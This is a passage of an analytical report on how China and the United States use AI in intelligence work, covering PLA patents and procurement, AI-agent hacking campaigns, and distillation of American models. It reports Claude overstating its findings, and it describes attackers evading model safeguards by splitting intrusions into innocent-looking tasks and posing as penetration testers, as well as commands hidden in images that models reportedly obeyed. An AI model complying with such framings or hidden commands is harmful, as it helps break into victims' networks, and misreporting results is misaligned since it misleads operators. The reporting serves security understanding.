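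The most ambitious design that Haver found is in an October 2024 patent application from a research academy of Norinco, a state-owned arms maker. The academy's engineers start with ChatGLM, a Chinese open-weight model, and gather five kinds of intelligence: open sources, human sources, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical data on weapons. They turn this material into nine datasets and use them to train the model further. When an analyst asks a question, the system looks up relevant items in a separate store of the latest intelligence and gives them to the model along with the question. Ready-made templates set out the model's role, its task, the background, the data and the form of the answer.

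Two months earlier, PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, had pointed out that a language model on its own has no information about events after its training. The store addresses this weakness, but a model that looks things up can still produce made-up facts. Military and civilian researchers who adapted Meta's Llama model for open-source intelligence (the study of material such as news, journals and social media) wrote in June 2024 that existing language models produced too much made-up information for direct use in that work. Other military researchers complained that they had too little suitable training data and that it was difficult to train models on state secrets.

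A patent describes a design that its owner may never build. Companies' claims are closer to evidence of use. DataExa, a contractor, advertises a "Tianji" military model for more than 70 kinds of task, including intelligence analysis. In its 2024 annual report, TRS, which sells open-source intelligence, names two military universities and "multiple defense departments" among the customers for its model.

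TRS's accounts show that its open-source intelligence business brought in 25 million yuan ($3.4 million) in 2024 and gained 90 defence customers. Even if all of that revenue came from those customers, they paid an average of about $38,000 each, which looks more like subscriptions and trials than a rebuilding of Chinese military intelligence.

In 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, drawing on research by Sunny Cheung. In one paper, members of a PLA unit distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code, and reported that the summaries were about as good as GPT-3.5's. Reuters described the unit as working on intelligence and cyber operations. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. This view appears to be based on the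 unit's code number. Code summaries could help with hacking, or equally with maintaining a missile unit's software.

Cheung points out that Chinese journals publish such work one or two years after researchers do it. The PLA's current systems are therefore probably better than those the papers describe. Secrecy also leads the papers to understate what the PLA can do, since the most useful results are the least likely to appear in a journal.

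### Learning from the other side

Chinese military researchers study American practice closely. In a May 2024 article, one of them described a programme by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, to explore generative AI for open-source intelligence. Haver thinks such articles help the People's Liberation Army copy what works.

Interest in a rival's AI is not new, nor is it necessarily a sign of a race. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) notes that the CIA was already worried about Soviet "artificial-intelligence" in 1964, when Soviet researchers were using machine learning to judge how badly patients were burned. Copying is better evidence for the third test than worry, because a service that copies a rival's method has changed its own work in response.

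*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 Chinese journals and newspapers, along with senior officers' statements. It found that the PLA aims to match or surpass the US military by the middle of the century and wants AI to connect every step from finding a target to attacking it. But many PLA decision-makers are starting to see that these connections could also create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

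### From requests to contracts

The largest body of evidence on what the PLA wants is its own procurement requests. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 requests for AI-related products and services that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keywords and a language model, then read a large subset themselves.

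Some of the PLA's requests closely match the stages of intelligence analysis. It wanted software to translate Ukrainian documents, recognise key leaders' voices in recordings, extract text from video and write weekly and monthly reports. It also wanted systems to read news and social media from around the world and predict unrest.

Many of the PLA's requests for sensors seem to be aimed at American strengths, especially submarines and satellites, which is good evidence that China is reacting to a rival. But the interest in the Ukrainian language suggests that the PLA also wants to learn from a war that neither China nor the United States is fighting directly. Other requests were for guarding bases, watching staff and producing faked video for use in Tibet, which China would need even without an American rival.

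CSET's count of 9,000 uses a definition of "AI-related" broad enough to include virtual reality and some data storage, and it covers only unclassified requests. Most requests were for small sums and gave suppliers three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think many were for prototypes. They could not tell whether the products worked or whether the PLA adopted them.

Contract awards provide stronger evidence. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, only 338 of which won more than one. This is consistent with a military that is trying many suppliers and has settled on few. Comparing the 2,857 awards with the 9,000 requests would not give a success rate, because several requests can belong to one project and some awards may never become public.

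Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, but only three likely purchases or attempted purchases for intelligence and another 15 plausible ones. In one of the three, a company ranked first in the bidding for a system to monitor the internet for signs of infectious disease. She also counted over 150 mentions of DeepSeek by May 2025, some duplicates, but none showed that the PLA was using its models for intelligence. A military unit in Anhui province, for instance, wanted DeepSeek for a cyber training range, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

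Reporters have run into similar limits. In 2025 Reuters found patents and tenders for AI that quickly analyses satellite and drone images, but could not establish whether the PLA had received the robot dogs it asked for in another tender (NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*). Reuters also could not verify every tender that researchers had shown it (Taipei Times, 2025).

The table shows how far each use had got according to the best public evidence.

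| Use of AI | Country | Evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating an intelligence report | US | CIA speech | Used at least once |
| Assistants on all analysts' systems | US | CIA speech | Planned |
| Teams of AI agents under officers | US | CIA speech | Planned within a decade |
| Searching and analysing open sources | China | Company's annual report | Seller claims military customers |
| Watching the internet for disease | China | Bidding results | Company came first in bidding |
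| Summarising code | China | Research paper | Tested |
| One model for five kinds of intelligence | China | Patent | Designed |
| Translating Ukrainian documents | China | PLA request | Requested |
| A library of faked video and audio | China | PLA request | Requested |

This is good evidence that both the United States and China intend to use AI in intelligence work, and some evidence that they already do. None of it comes from an outsider who saw a system in everyday use. The United States appears to be further along, but it may only appear so because a CIA official gave a speech and his Chinese counterparts did not.

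This evidence also doesn't show that either side gained an advantage. To show that, someone would have to compare each side's analysts with and without AI on questions whose answers later became known. Intelligence services may secretly test their own analysts this way, but they can hardly test a rival's.

### How AI helps to catch spies

Most public discussion of AI in intelligence is about analysis. Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, writes about human spying instead. His article appeared in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, but the views are his own. He says more about what officers should do than about what they do now.

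A case officer, who recruits and runs human sources, has to meet them without being seen. Following a well-trained officer used to take several teams with vehicles, so only the most capable services could do it regularly. Cameras and small drones make this surveillance cheaper, and AI removes the need for someone to watch all the footage. If an officer brushes past a stranger in the street, software can flag it as a possible handover, identify the stranger by face and start tracking that person too.

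Stored footage is a further danger. Suppose an officer hides a memory card in a park, and a source collects it a week later. Even if nobody sees either visit at the time, a security service that later suspects the officer can search its recordings for everyone who stopped at the same spot and trace where each of them came from.

Mulligan sees a limit to this, because no service can check every paper cup dropped in a city for the occasional one that contains a memory card. But it can check every cup dropped by a person it already suspects, so an officer's cover, the false reason for being in the country, matters more than before. Mulligan expects services to use more officers who pose as business people or other private citizens rather than as diplomats. He also thinks a traitor who sold the names of CIA trainees, as Harold Nicholson did to Moscow, could now do catastrophic harm.

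The Chinese requests suggest that such surveillance is practical on a large scale, at least around military bases. One was for more than 1,000 cameras and 250 drones. Others were for cameras that recognise masked people or identify people by how they walk.

The PLA also wants to find people whom a foreign service might recruit. It requested software to search people's phones and accounts for gambling, online loans and visits to pornographic sites, and to score each person's risk. Probasco and colleagues could not always tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians. Recruiters have long used debt and embarrassing secrets to pressure people, so a service that had the data could use the same software to find likely recruits in another country's army.

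Officers can also use AI. The software that helps a shop choose a location can help a CIA officer choose a meeting place and plan a roundabout route that exposes anyone following. But the security service can use similar software to predict the route. Mulligan recommends that officers add odd choices that no model would suggest. If both sides start with the same tools, their gains largely cancel out, as the fourth test requires, and the outcome depends on skills they can't buy.

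### Choosing sources and checking them

AI may be more useful before a meeting than during one. Mulligan suggests that an officer could give a language model a person's social media posts and the CIA's reports on them, then ask how to approach that person. The model might suggest what to wear, where to meet and which objections to expect. He also wants officers to learn enough about AI to recognise valuable information when they hear it. He thinks some AI researchers will care little about helping America beat China, but may respond to the argument that only the United States will develop AI safely.

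Most "walk-ins", people who approach the CIA offering secrets, are useless. Some are frauds, and a few are "dangles", whom a hostile service has sent in the hope that the CIA will recruit them. Mulligan suggests that an AI system could hold the first conversation with walk-ins, so that fewer officers are exposed.

Mulligan also cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory by reading their faces and eye movements. If 50 of a service's 1,000 sources were making things up, a system that accurate with both liars and honest people would catch 49 of the liars but also accuse 19 honest sources. He expects worse performance in the field. At 80 per cent accuracy, the system would catch 40 liars and accuse 190 honest people, so more than four out of five accusations would be false. A service could use the results to decide whom to investigate further,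 but it would be foolish to dismiss sources because of them.

AI makes it easier for human sources to fabricate intelligence. A source who has lost access to secrets but wants to keep being paid can give a language model his colleagues' names, the structure of the office and all his earlier reports, and ask for a plausible new one. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no company has a record of what he asked. In the past, Mulligan writes, a fraud usually needed an intelligence service's help to produce convincing photographs or documents. Now anyone can make them, including officials with impressive job titles who never had access to secrets.

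The service can respond by checking whether the source works where he claims to and meets the people he describes. Mulligan thinks small drones could do this cheaply. Such checks would expose a clerk who invented a job, but not a real official who attends real meetings and makes up what people said there.

### An example of measure and countermeasure

In 2023, military researchers in Beijing described their fear that a rival would use AI to forge technical documents and mislead Chinese specialists who study foreign weapons. The danger is greater if AI is also used to read those documents.

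Suppose a Chinese institute uses a language model to read American journals, patents and company websites and summarise progress on a new sonar. American counterintelligence officers publish forged test results to mislead the institute's engineers. If the same false figure appears on several sites, the model may treat it as confirmed. DataExa says that its model can check facts against several sources, but this does little to catch a false figure when the same forger wrote all of them.

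The institute then adds a detector. If it catches 90 per cent of forgeries and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of genuine documents, then from 1,000 genuine documents and 100 forgeries, 950 genuine documents and 10 forgeries get through, so about 1 per cent of the model's input is false. The Americans respond by producing 10,000 forgeries, which costs little with AI. Now 1,000 forgeries get through, and more than half of the model's input is false. To bring the share back to 1 per cent, the detector would have to catch 99.9 per cent of forgeries.

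A better countermeasure is to judge documents by their source rather than their appearance. The 2023 researchers recommended technology for tracing where AI-generated content comes from, and the institute could restrict its model to documents from publishers with a reliable record. The Americans would then have to corrupt those publishers, which is slower and more likely to be exposed. They would also mislead their own scientists and allies, who read the same journals, and they may never learn whether the Chinese believed the forgery.

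A forger can also attack the model directly. Cheung describes an experiment in which researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships. GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly obeyed them. A model that only writes summaries might be tricked into leaving something out, but one that can also send messages or change files could do more damage. A careful service would therefore limit what its models can do.

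Haver recommends that Western services prepare for China to use such forgeries against them. Her evidence includes Chinese influence campaigns that used AI, a patent for using faked video to sway an enemy's decisions, and Chinese researchers' fear that the West will use forgeries against China. That fear is weak evidence that China plans to use them itself. But if each side treats the other's fear as a sign of intent, both will prepare, as the security dilemma predicts.

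Mulligan gives the example of a country that makes ten fake phone calls for every real one. A rival that intercepts them all has only a one in eleven chance of picking a real call at random, but a human source who knows which conversations took place can tell the rival which recordings to trust. Mulligan therefore expects human sources to become more valuable as technical collection becomes cheap and unreliable. He is a former case officer and might be expected to think so, but his argument is sound as long as the source is honest and not a double agent vouching for the fakes.

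## Case reports of espionage carried out with AI agents

Outsiders cannot watch a spy service's analysts use AI, but an intrusion leaves traces on other people's machines. The victim, the victim's software suppliers or the company that supplies the attacker's AI model may find them. Two campaigns are publicly documented in enough detail to examine closely. Anthropic disclosed one in November 2025, and the other is a series of break-ins in 2026 by hackers using a tool called Artex.

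### The Claude Code campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its product for writing and running software, to break into other organisations' networks. The company spent ten days tracing the activity, banned the accounts as it found them and alerted the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them.

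The group had written software that split each intrusion into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked innocent by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing a client's defences, which is common and legitimate work.

An intrusion went roughly like this:

1. A person chose the target.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems and looked for weaknesses.
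3. Claude wrote code to exploit a weakness and tested it, and a person approved the attack.
4. Inside the network, Claude collected passwords and worked out what each one opened. A person authorised access to the most sensitive systems.
5. Claude extracted data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service, and a person decided what to keep.
6. Claude wrote up what it had done, so that another operator could take over.

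In the fifth step, Claude did some of the sorting of stolen data that analysts normally do. Anthropic also saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. A person spending ten minutes on each four-hour job could supervise 24 at once. The real number was probably lower, because Claude often overstated its results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its findings. If checking raised the time a person spent on each job to an hour, they could supervise only four at once.

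### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Several security specialists thought that Anthropic had published too little to support its claims. It did not name any victims or explain how it had linked the group to the Chinese state. It also left out the technical traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that security companies normally publish so others can look for the same intruder.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the lack of traces and said the attackers had not invented anything new. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told the technology site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had originally said Claude made thousands of requests per second. The actual figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per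 second.

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is hard to interpret too. Anthropic inferred it from the volume, speed and pattern of requests. But for decades hackers have used programs that automatically send thousands of requests, so the agents could have carried out most of the activity without supplying a large share of the skill. People chose the targets and built the software that coordinated the agents. Anthropic agrees with Beaumont on one point, since it found that the group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools.

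Anthropic had a commercial reason to publicise the case, because it sells Claude to defenders and its report ends by recommending AI for defence. But it also admitted that Claude had helped a foreign state to spy and had made up some of the results, which is unlikely to attract customers. Its description of what Claude did has since become more believable. In government tests in 2026, the best models completed most of a long simulated attack by themselves, and attackers using Artex have worked in much the same way. The link to the Chinese state still depends on Anthropic's word.

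### A testing tool that attackers adopted

The public record on Artex is better because anybody could download the code and several companies have independently studied its use. A Chinese engineer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It was meant for penetration testing, in which an organisation lets somebody attack its systems to find the weak points. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a team of AI agents tries to achieve it.

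Attackers were using Artex by August. In October, after attacks on South Korean and Japanese financial companies, the developer withdrew the code and denied responsibility for crimes that others had committed with it (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). Other programmers had already copied the code, and at least one Chinese company now sells access to a version.

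The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, explains that Artex has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to an outside model such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi. Attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI says this is because these models are capable, fairly cheap, and show no noticeable safeguards when the user describes the work as penetration testing.

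Some intrusions took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 control panels for running Artex exposed on the internet. The FBI thinks the total is probably much higher, because many installations are behind firewalls. But a control panel does not necessarily mean an attack took place, and some presumably belong to legitimate testers.

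The preference for cheap models is evidence against the idea that whoever has the best AI will win. Artex mostly tries well-known weaknesses quickly on many systems, which takes persistence more than brilliance. It does especially well against neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services that nobody has updated. A model several months behind the frontier is good enough for this.

Cheap models also make attackers harder to stop. Anthropic could see what GTG-1002 was doing and close its accounts, but no provider can monitor or cut off an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computers. Other attackers steal access to models. Amazon found Chinese-linked groups that ran AI models with stolen credentials and used the models to find more credentials to steal, according to Greig (2026) in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*.

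### How many organisations the ConnectWise hackers entered

In October 2026, Microsoft blamed one large Artex campaign on Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese government. The hackers had stolen credentials from a backup service run by ConnectWise, an American software company. Customers had given this service access to their Microsoft accounts, so the credentials offered a way into many organisations at once.

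Storm-0940 made as many as 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, and more than 111,000 attempts failed on 11 October alone. Greig reports that, according to Microsoft, most of the group's targeting was unsuccessful, but the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations".

EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) reports that Microsoft counted attempted sign-ins by the hackers at more than 2,250 tenants. A tenant is one organisation's own part of Microsoft's online services. The FBI's alert makes the damage sound greater, stating that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". Microsoft's version is more reliable because the company runs the service and could see the attempts. Nobody has published how many tenants the hackers entered.

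### Breaches at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department

Reports of three breaches of US government systems came out within a few days in November 2026. One affected the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database that police forces use to share information about suspects. Another led the Agriculture Department to take its farm payment systems offline. The third affected a system used by the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images.

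The CIA system that the hackers breached was unclassified, as Starks (2026) separately confirmed in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*. People familiar with the breach said that no classified material was in danger, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). Some headlines and translations nonetheless give the impression that the hackers reached classified CIA networks. Infobae's *Con la ayuda de la inteligencia artificial, China habría hackeado varias agencias* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, calls the networks "confidenciales". AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) calls them "sensitive" in its account of the same report.

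An unclassified system can still be worth breaking into. This one searched public material for intelligence, and such systems may also hold data bought from commercial brokers, which can reveal a lot about people when combined with other records. A rival might also use a log of analysts' searches to work out what the CIA was interested in. It is not clear which data the hackers saw.

### The evidence that China was responsible

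In late November, investigators did not know who had broken into the CIA's system, though early signs pointed to China. On 4 December, The New York Times reported that anonymous officials now thought China-linked hackers were the most likely culprits in all three cases. No US agency has made the accusation publicly.

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the newspaper that his government objected to hacking accusations meant "to smear China". He called for countries to agree on rules for AI and cyber security. In October a foreign ministry spokeswoman had denied knowledge of the South Korean attacks.

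According to YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026), the officials relied on three kinds of evidence: the use of Artex, other technical traces, and the choice of targets. They did not publish the other technical traces, so outsiders can judge only the use of Artex and the choice of targets.

The use of Artex in an attack proves little about who carried it out. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have misused it. Storm-0940, Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon are Chinese, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean, and Storm-3358 is criminal. There may be other users that Microsoft has not identified.

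A hacking tool becomes weaker evidence of who carried out an intrusion as its use spreads. Suppose investigators initially put the probability that China is responsible at 50 per cent, and Chinese state hackers use a certain tool in 30 per cent of their intrusions. If all other suspects use it in only 1 per cent of theirs, finding the tool raises the probability of Chinese responsibility to 97 per cent. If the others use it in 20 per cent, the probability rises only to 60 per cent. The Chinese hackers whom the NSA traced in Buchanan's account had their own source code and tools, from which investigators learned far more than they can from a tool downloaded from GitHub.

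SpyCloud, a Texan security company, studied a server that the hackers appeared to be renting and found that the activity matched the working day in China. This helps to rule out hackers in places such as Russia or Brazil, but not the other groups known to use Artex. YAC News reports that one criminal group is based in Cambodia, where a nine-to-five day runs from ten to six Beijing time, and in North Korea it runs from eight to four. AI agents also work at night, so the hours of activity on a server may reflect when a person checks the results more than when the attack takes place.

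The choice of targets is also ambiguous. A foreign intelligence service has obvious reasons to want access to a CIA system, and it could use the FBI's database to see whether American police were looking for any of its people. Farm payments are a less obvious target for spies. But Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the Times that China's services keep long lists of targets and are often among the first to use a new tool.

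It is therefore reasonable to suspect hackers linked to China, but the public evidence is not strong. The officials also did not say whether the hackers worked for the MSS, the PLA or a private contractor. In August the US Justice Department described a company in Nanjing that had run hacking platforms for both the MSS and the PLA since at least 2018. The department soon had to correct its announcement, because the Senate and the Federal Reserve had been targeted with the company's tools but not breached. As in the ConnectWise case, an official statement had reported an attempt as a success.

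### Russia, North Korea and Anthropic's later report

Russian hackers have used AI in a more limited way. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported that emails to Ukrainian government bodies had carried a malicious program called LameHug. The team linked the program with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. Once on a computer, LameHug used Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, to write the commands for collecting information about the machine and copying documents.

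The model did much less here than in the Claude campaign, since a programmer could have written the same commands in advance. Generating them on the spot makes the program harder to recognise, but it requires a connection to the model that a defender can notice and cut. The case is more interesting for showing that Russia's hackers could use a free Chinese model against Ukraine, even though Russia has no frontier model of its own.

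Microsoft and OpenAI had reported an even milder use in February 2024, when they found the same Russian group asking a language model about satellite communications and radar. They also caught Chinese, Iranian and North Korean hackers using models for research, translation and help with code. The Claude campaign came about a year and a half later.

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Countering misuse of AI*, a much broader report than the one it published in November 2025. The earlier report covered a single campaign, while the later one covers misuse in general, of which spying is only a part. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software maintained by Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, lists more than 30 of Anthropic's code names under the 2026 report and one under the 2025 report. Because the reports differ in scope, these counts are not evidence that espionage with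 AI grew thirtyfold.

### Chinese accusations against American agencies

China says it is the victim. In August 2026, after American officials seized internet domains that they said Chinese state hackers had used, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the allegations baseless and accused the United States of "slinging mud" (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*). CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026) also reports a warning against "smearing" China.

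Lin's main example was China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the standard time that the country's communications, banks and power grids rely on. In October 2025 the MSS accused the NSA of a long operation against the centre, which it said began in 2022 with the mobile phones of some staff. Lin said that the NSA had prepared to disrupt the centre as well as spy on it, and complained that the United States had never responded. American officials make similar accusations against Chinese hackers in American infrastructure.

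An earlier accusation, unlike the one about the time centre, involved AI. In April 2025, police in Harbin accused three named people of working for the NSA and attacking computer systems around that year's Asian Winter Games. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, said the attackers appeared to have used AI to write some of their code. This is weak evidence, because it is hard to tell whether a person or a model wrote a given piece of code, and because Zhou's company sells AI for cyber defence.

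These claims come from a government that controls its press, but there is other evidence that the United States spies on China. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked show that the NSA breaks into Chinese networks. President Trump said in November 2026 that the two countries spy on each other and that he thought the Americans were better at it, as Infobae reports. The NSA quite likely spied on important Chinese institutions, but it is unknown whether it used AI agents to do so.

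### More speed, less stealth

The clearest change in these cases is their speed and breadth. American officials and experts found it unusual for so many intrusions to succeed at once, and thought AI was making it easier for Chinese hackers to get in, even if they did not always get far. GTG-1002 attacked about 30 organisations, and Storm-0940 targeted hundreds.

The hackers' methods have changed less. Greig's *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (2026) reports that Microsoft found Artex uses existing techniques and, by default, does nothing to hide. It sends many different requests in a short time, which makes it fairly easy to recognise. Joe Lin, head of Twenty, an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, said that such attackers were "trading off on stealth" and on depth (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*).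 This fits Chesney and Smeets's suspicion that operations become less secret as they grow in scale.

An attack that sets off an alarm can still succeed if nobody responds in time. An intruder who triggers an alert at two in the morning may have what he wants by five and be gone before anyone at the company reads it. The FBI warns that the speed of these attacks leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response. Automatic defences can act fast enough, however, and in one intrusion the FBI describes, security software blocked the agents' attempts to reach the servers that control access to the whole network.

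Losing stealth can do serious harm to a spy's work, because access that lasts for years is often worth more than a single theft. Salt Typhoon's best-known operation relied on patient hackers and took place before Artex existed. By 2024 the group had got into at least nine American telecommunications companies, which allegedly gave it access to communications from the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. The group has since added Artex to its other tools. A service with both kinds of tool might use Artex against large numbers of ordinary targets and keep its best people for the few where it wants to stay hidden.

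Noisy intruders are the most likely to get caught, so the reported cases may not be typical. Artex's lack of concealment is evident from its code, so it does not depend on which attacks came to light. But it is not evidence about agents that an intelligence service has built for itself. If the NSA or the MSS had agents that moved slowly and covered their tracks, these case reports would probably not include them.

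### The spread to criminals

Criminals began using Artex within weeks of its release. They stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that Storm-3358 began using Artex against financial companies in October, about a month after the first attacks that Microsoft attributes to Storm-0940.

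In earlier cases, governments often had a longer head start. The NSA developed EternalBlue, a method for breaking into Windows computers, and used it for years. After a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in 2017, North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, an attack that disabled hospital computers in Britain. By contrast, spies and criminals could download Artex on the same day.

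This matters for the third test because a private engineer released Artex, and neither government built it to get ahead of the other. State hackers used it because it was free and worked. It made their operations faster without requiring a larger budget or a move by the rival. A defender who improves security because of Artex is responding to criminals and several states, and would have reason to do so even if China and the United States were on good terms.

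### Whose operations come to light

Nearly all the detailed reports come from American companies, and each sees only part of what happens. Anthropic can monitor the use of Claude but not of DeepSeek. Microsoft sees attacks on its own customers, many of whom are in the West. Both companies might miss an intruder who used a Chinese model against a Chinese or Iranian network.

Companies also have reasons not to publish what they see. An American firm that exposed an NSA operation could lose government contracts and endanger its own country's spying. In 2015, a Russian company, Kaspersky, revealed the work of the "Equation Group", which most specialists believe was part of the NSA. Chinese security companies also expose American hackers, but not Chinese ones.

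Chinese-linked groups account for most publicly known cases of espionage with AI agents, but this doesn't show that American agencies hold back or which country does more of it. American agencies have easier access to the best models and, according to Michael Ellis, intend to run more aggressive operations. If they use AI agents well, the victims may not know, and a Chinese ministry that finds an American AI agent in its network may prefer to watch it quietly.

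## Case reports of spying on AI developers and protecting them

Spies also target AI developers. A rival can take four things from them: their models' weights, their methods for building the models, the models' outputs, and their people. There is good public evidence of theft for some of these and almost none for others.

### What each is worth and how developers guard it

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why weights are the most valuable thing to steal from an AI developer. Training a frontier model takes data, skill and a huge amount of computing power. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights needs only enough computers to run the model, and can remove its safeguards and use it without the developer watching.

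Model weights are easier to defend because their size makes them slow to copy. RAND expected frontier models to fill terabytes of storage. At 100 megabits per second, a common speed for a home connection, copying one terabyte takes about 22 hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, it takes about three months. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025. Most employees never need to read the weights, so a developer can also restrict them to an interface that returns only the model's answers.

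Methods are much smaller. RAND points out that an engineer can memorize a model's design, and that many researchers and engineers need to know it to do their jobs. A thief who has only the method still has to pay for training, but can reuse the method for every later model. Developers guard methods by limiting what each employee knows, logging downloads, and suing people who take documents when they leave.

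A model's outputs are the easiest to take because developers sell them. RAND put the cost of running a model like GPT-4 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Even at ten times that price, 10 billion tokens would cost $500,000. Developers forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs and close the accounts of those they catch.

People who develop AI know things that nobody wrote down, such as which experiments failed and why. A rival can hire these people openly or recruit them as spies. To prevent this, their employers can pay them well and make them sign confidentiality agreements, and a government can stop them from leaving the country.

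### Distillation by Chinese companies

A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. One of them describes a small-scale example of distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was that the result of one expensive query could be reused many times.

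In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused groups, mainly Chinese ones, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander" (PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*).

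In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

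American developers restrict access from China, so the six companies allegedly went through "transfer stations", grey-market services that forward questions and hide their origin. Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions that the companies had bought in bulk. If an American developer blocked one route, software switched to another.

The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but some of the dates don't fit. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 came out after R1. Three of those, including GPT-5, did not appear until August 2025 or later. DeepSeek may have used some of the eight to train updated versions of V3 and R1, but the eight cannot explain how good the original R1 was.

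The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' development. Judging by Anthropic's own figures, some relied on Claude much more than others. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three of the companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000, or 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, which may have relied more on other companies' models.

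Billions of tokens are a tiny part of a model's training data. Ten billion would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek reported training V3. However, developers tend to use distilled examples late in training, to teach skills such as reasoning to a model that already has general knowledge. At that stage, a few thousand good examples can make a big difference.

### The Chinese defence and the dispute over how much distillation explains

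US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side replied that distillation is a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the regulators were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

The defence is partly right. The three US agencies themselves call distillation legitimate and useful, and it is not illegal. Violating OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms is a breach of contract, which is very different from hacking into a network. It is also awkward for American developers to complain about copying, since they trained their models on books and websites without asking most of the writers. But using fraudulent accounts and disguising locations are harder to defend as standard practice.

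The same US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

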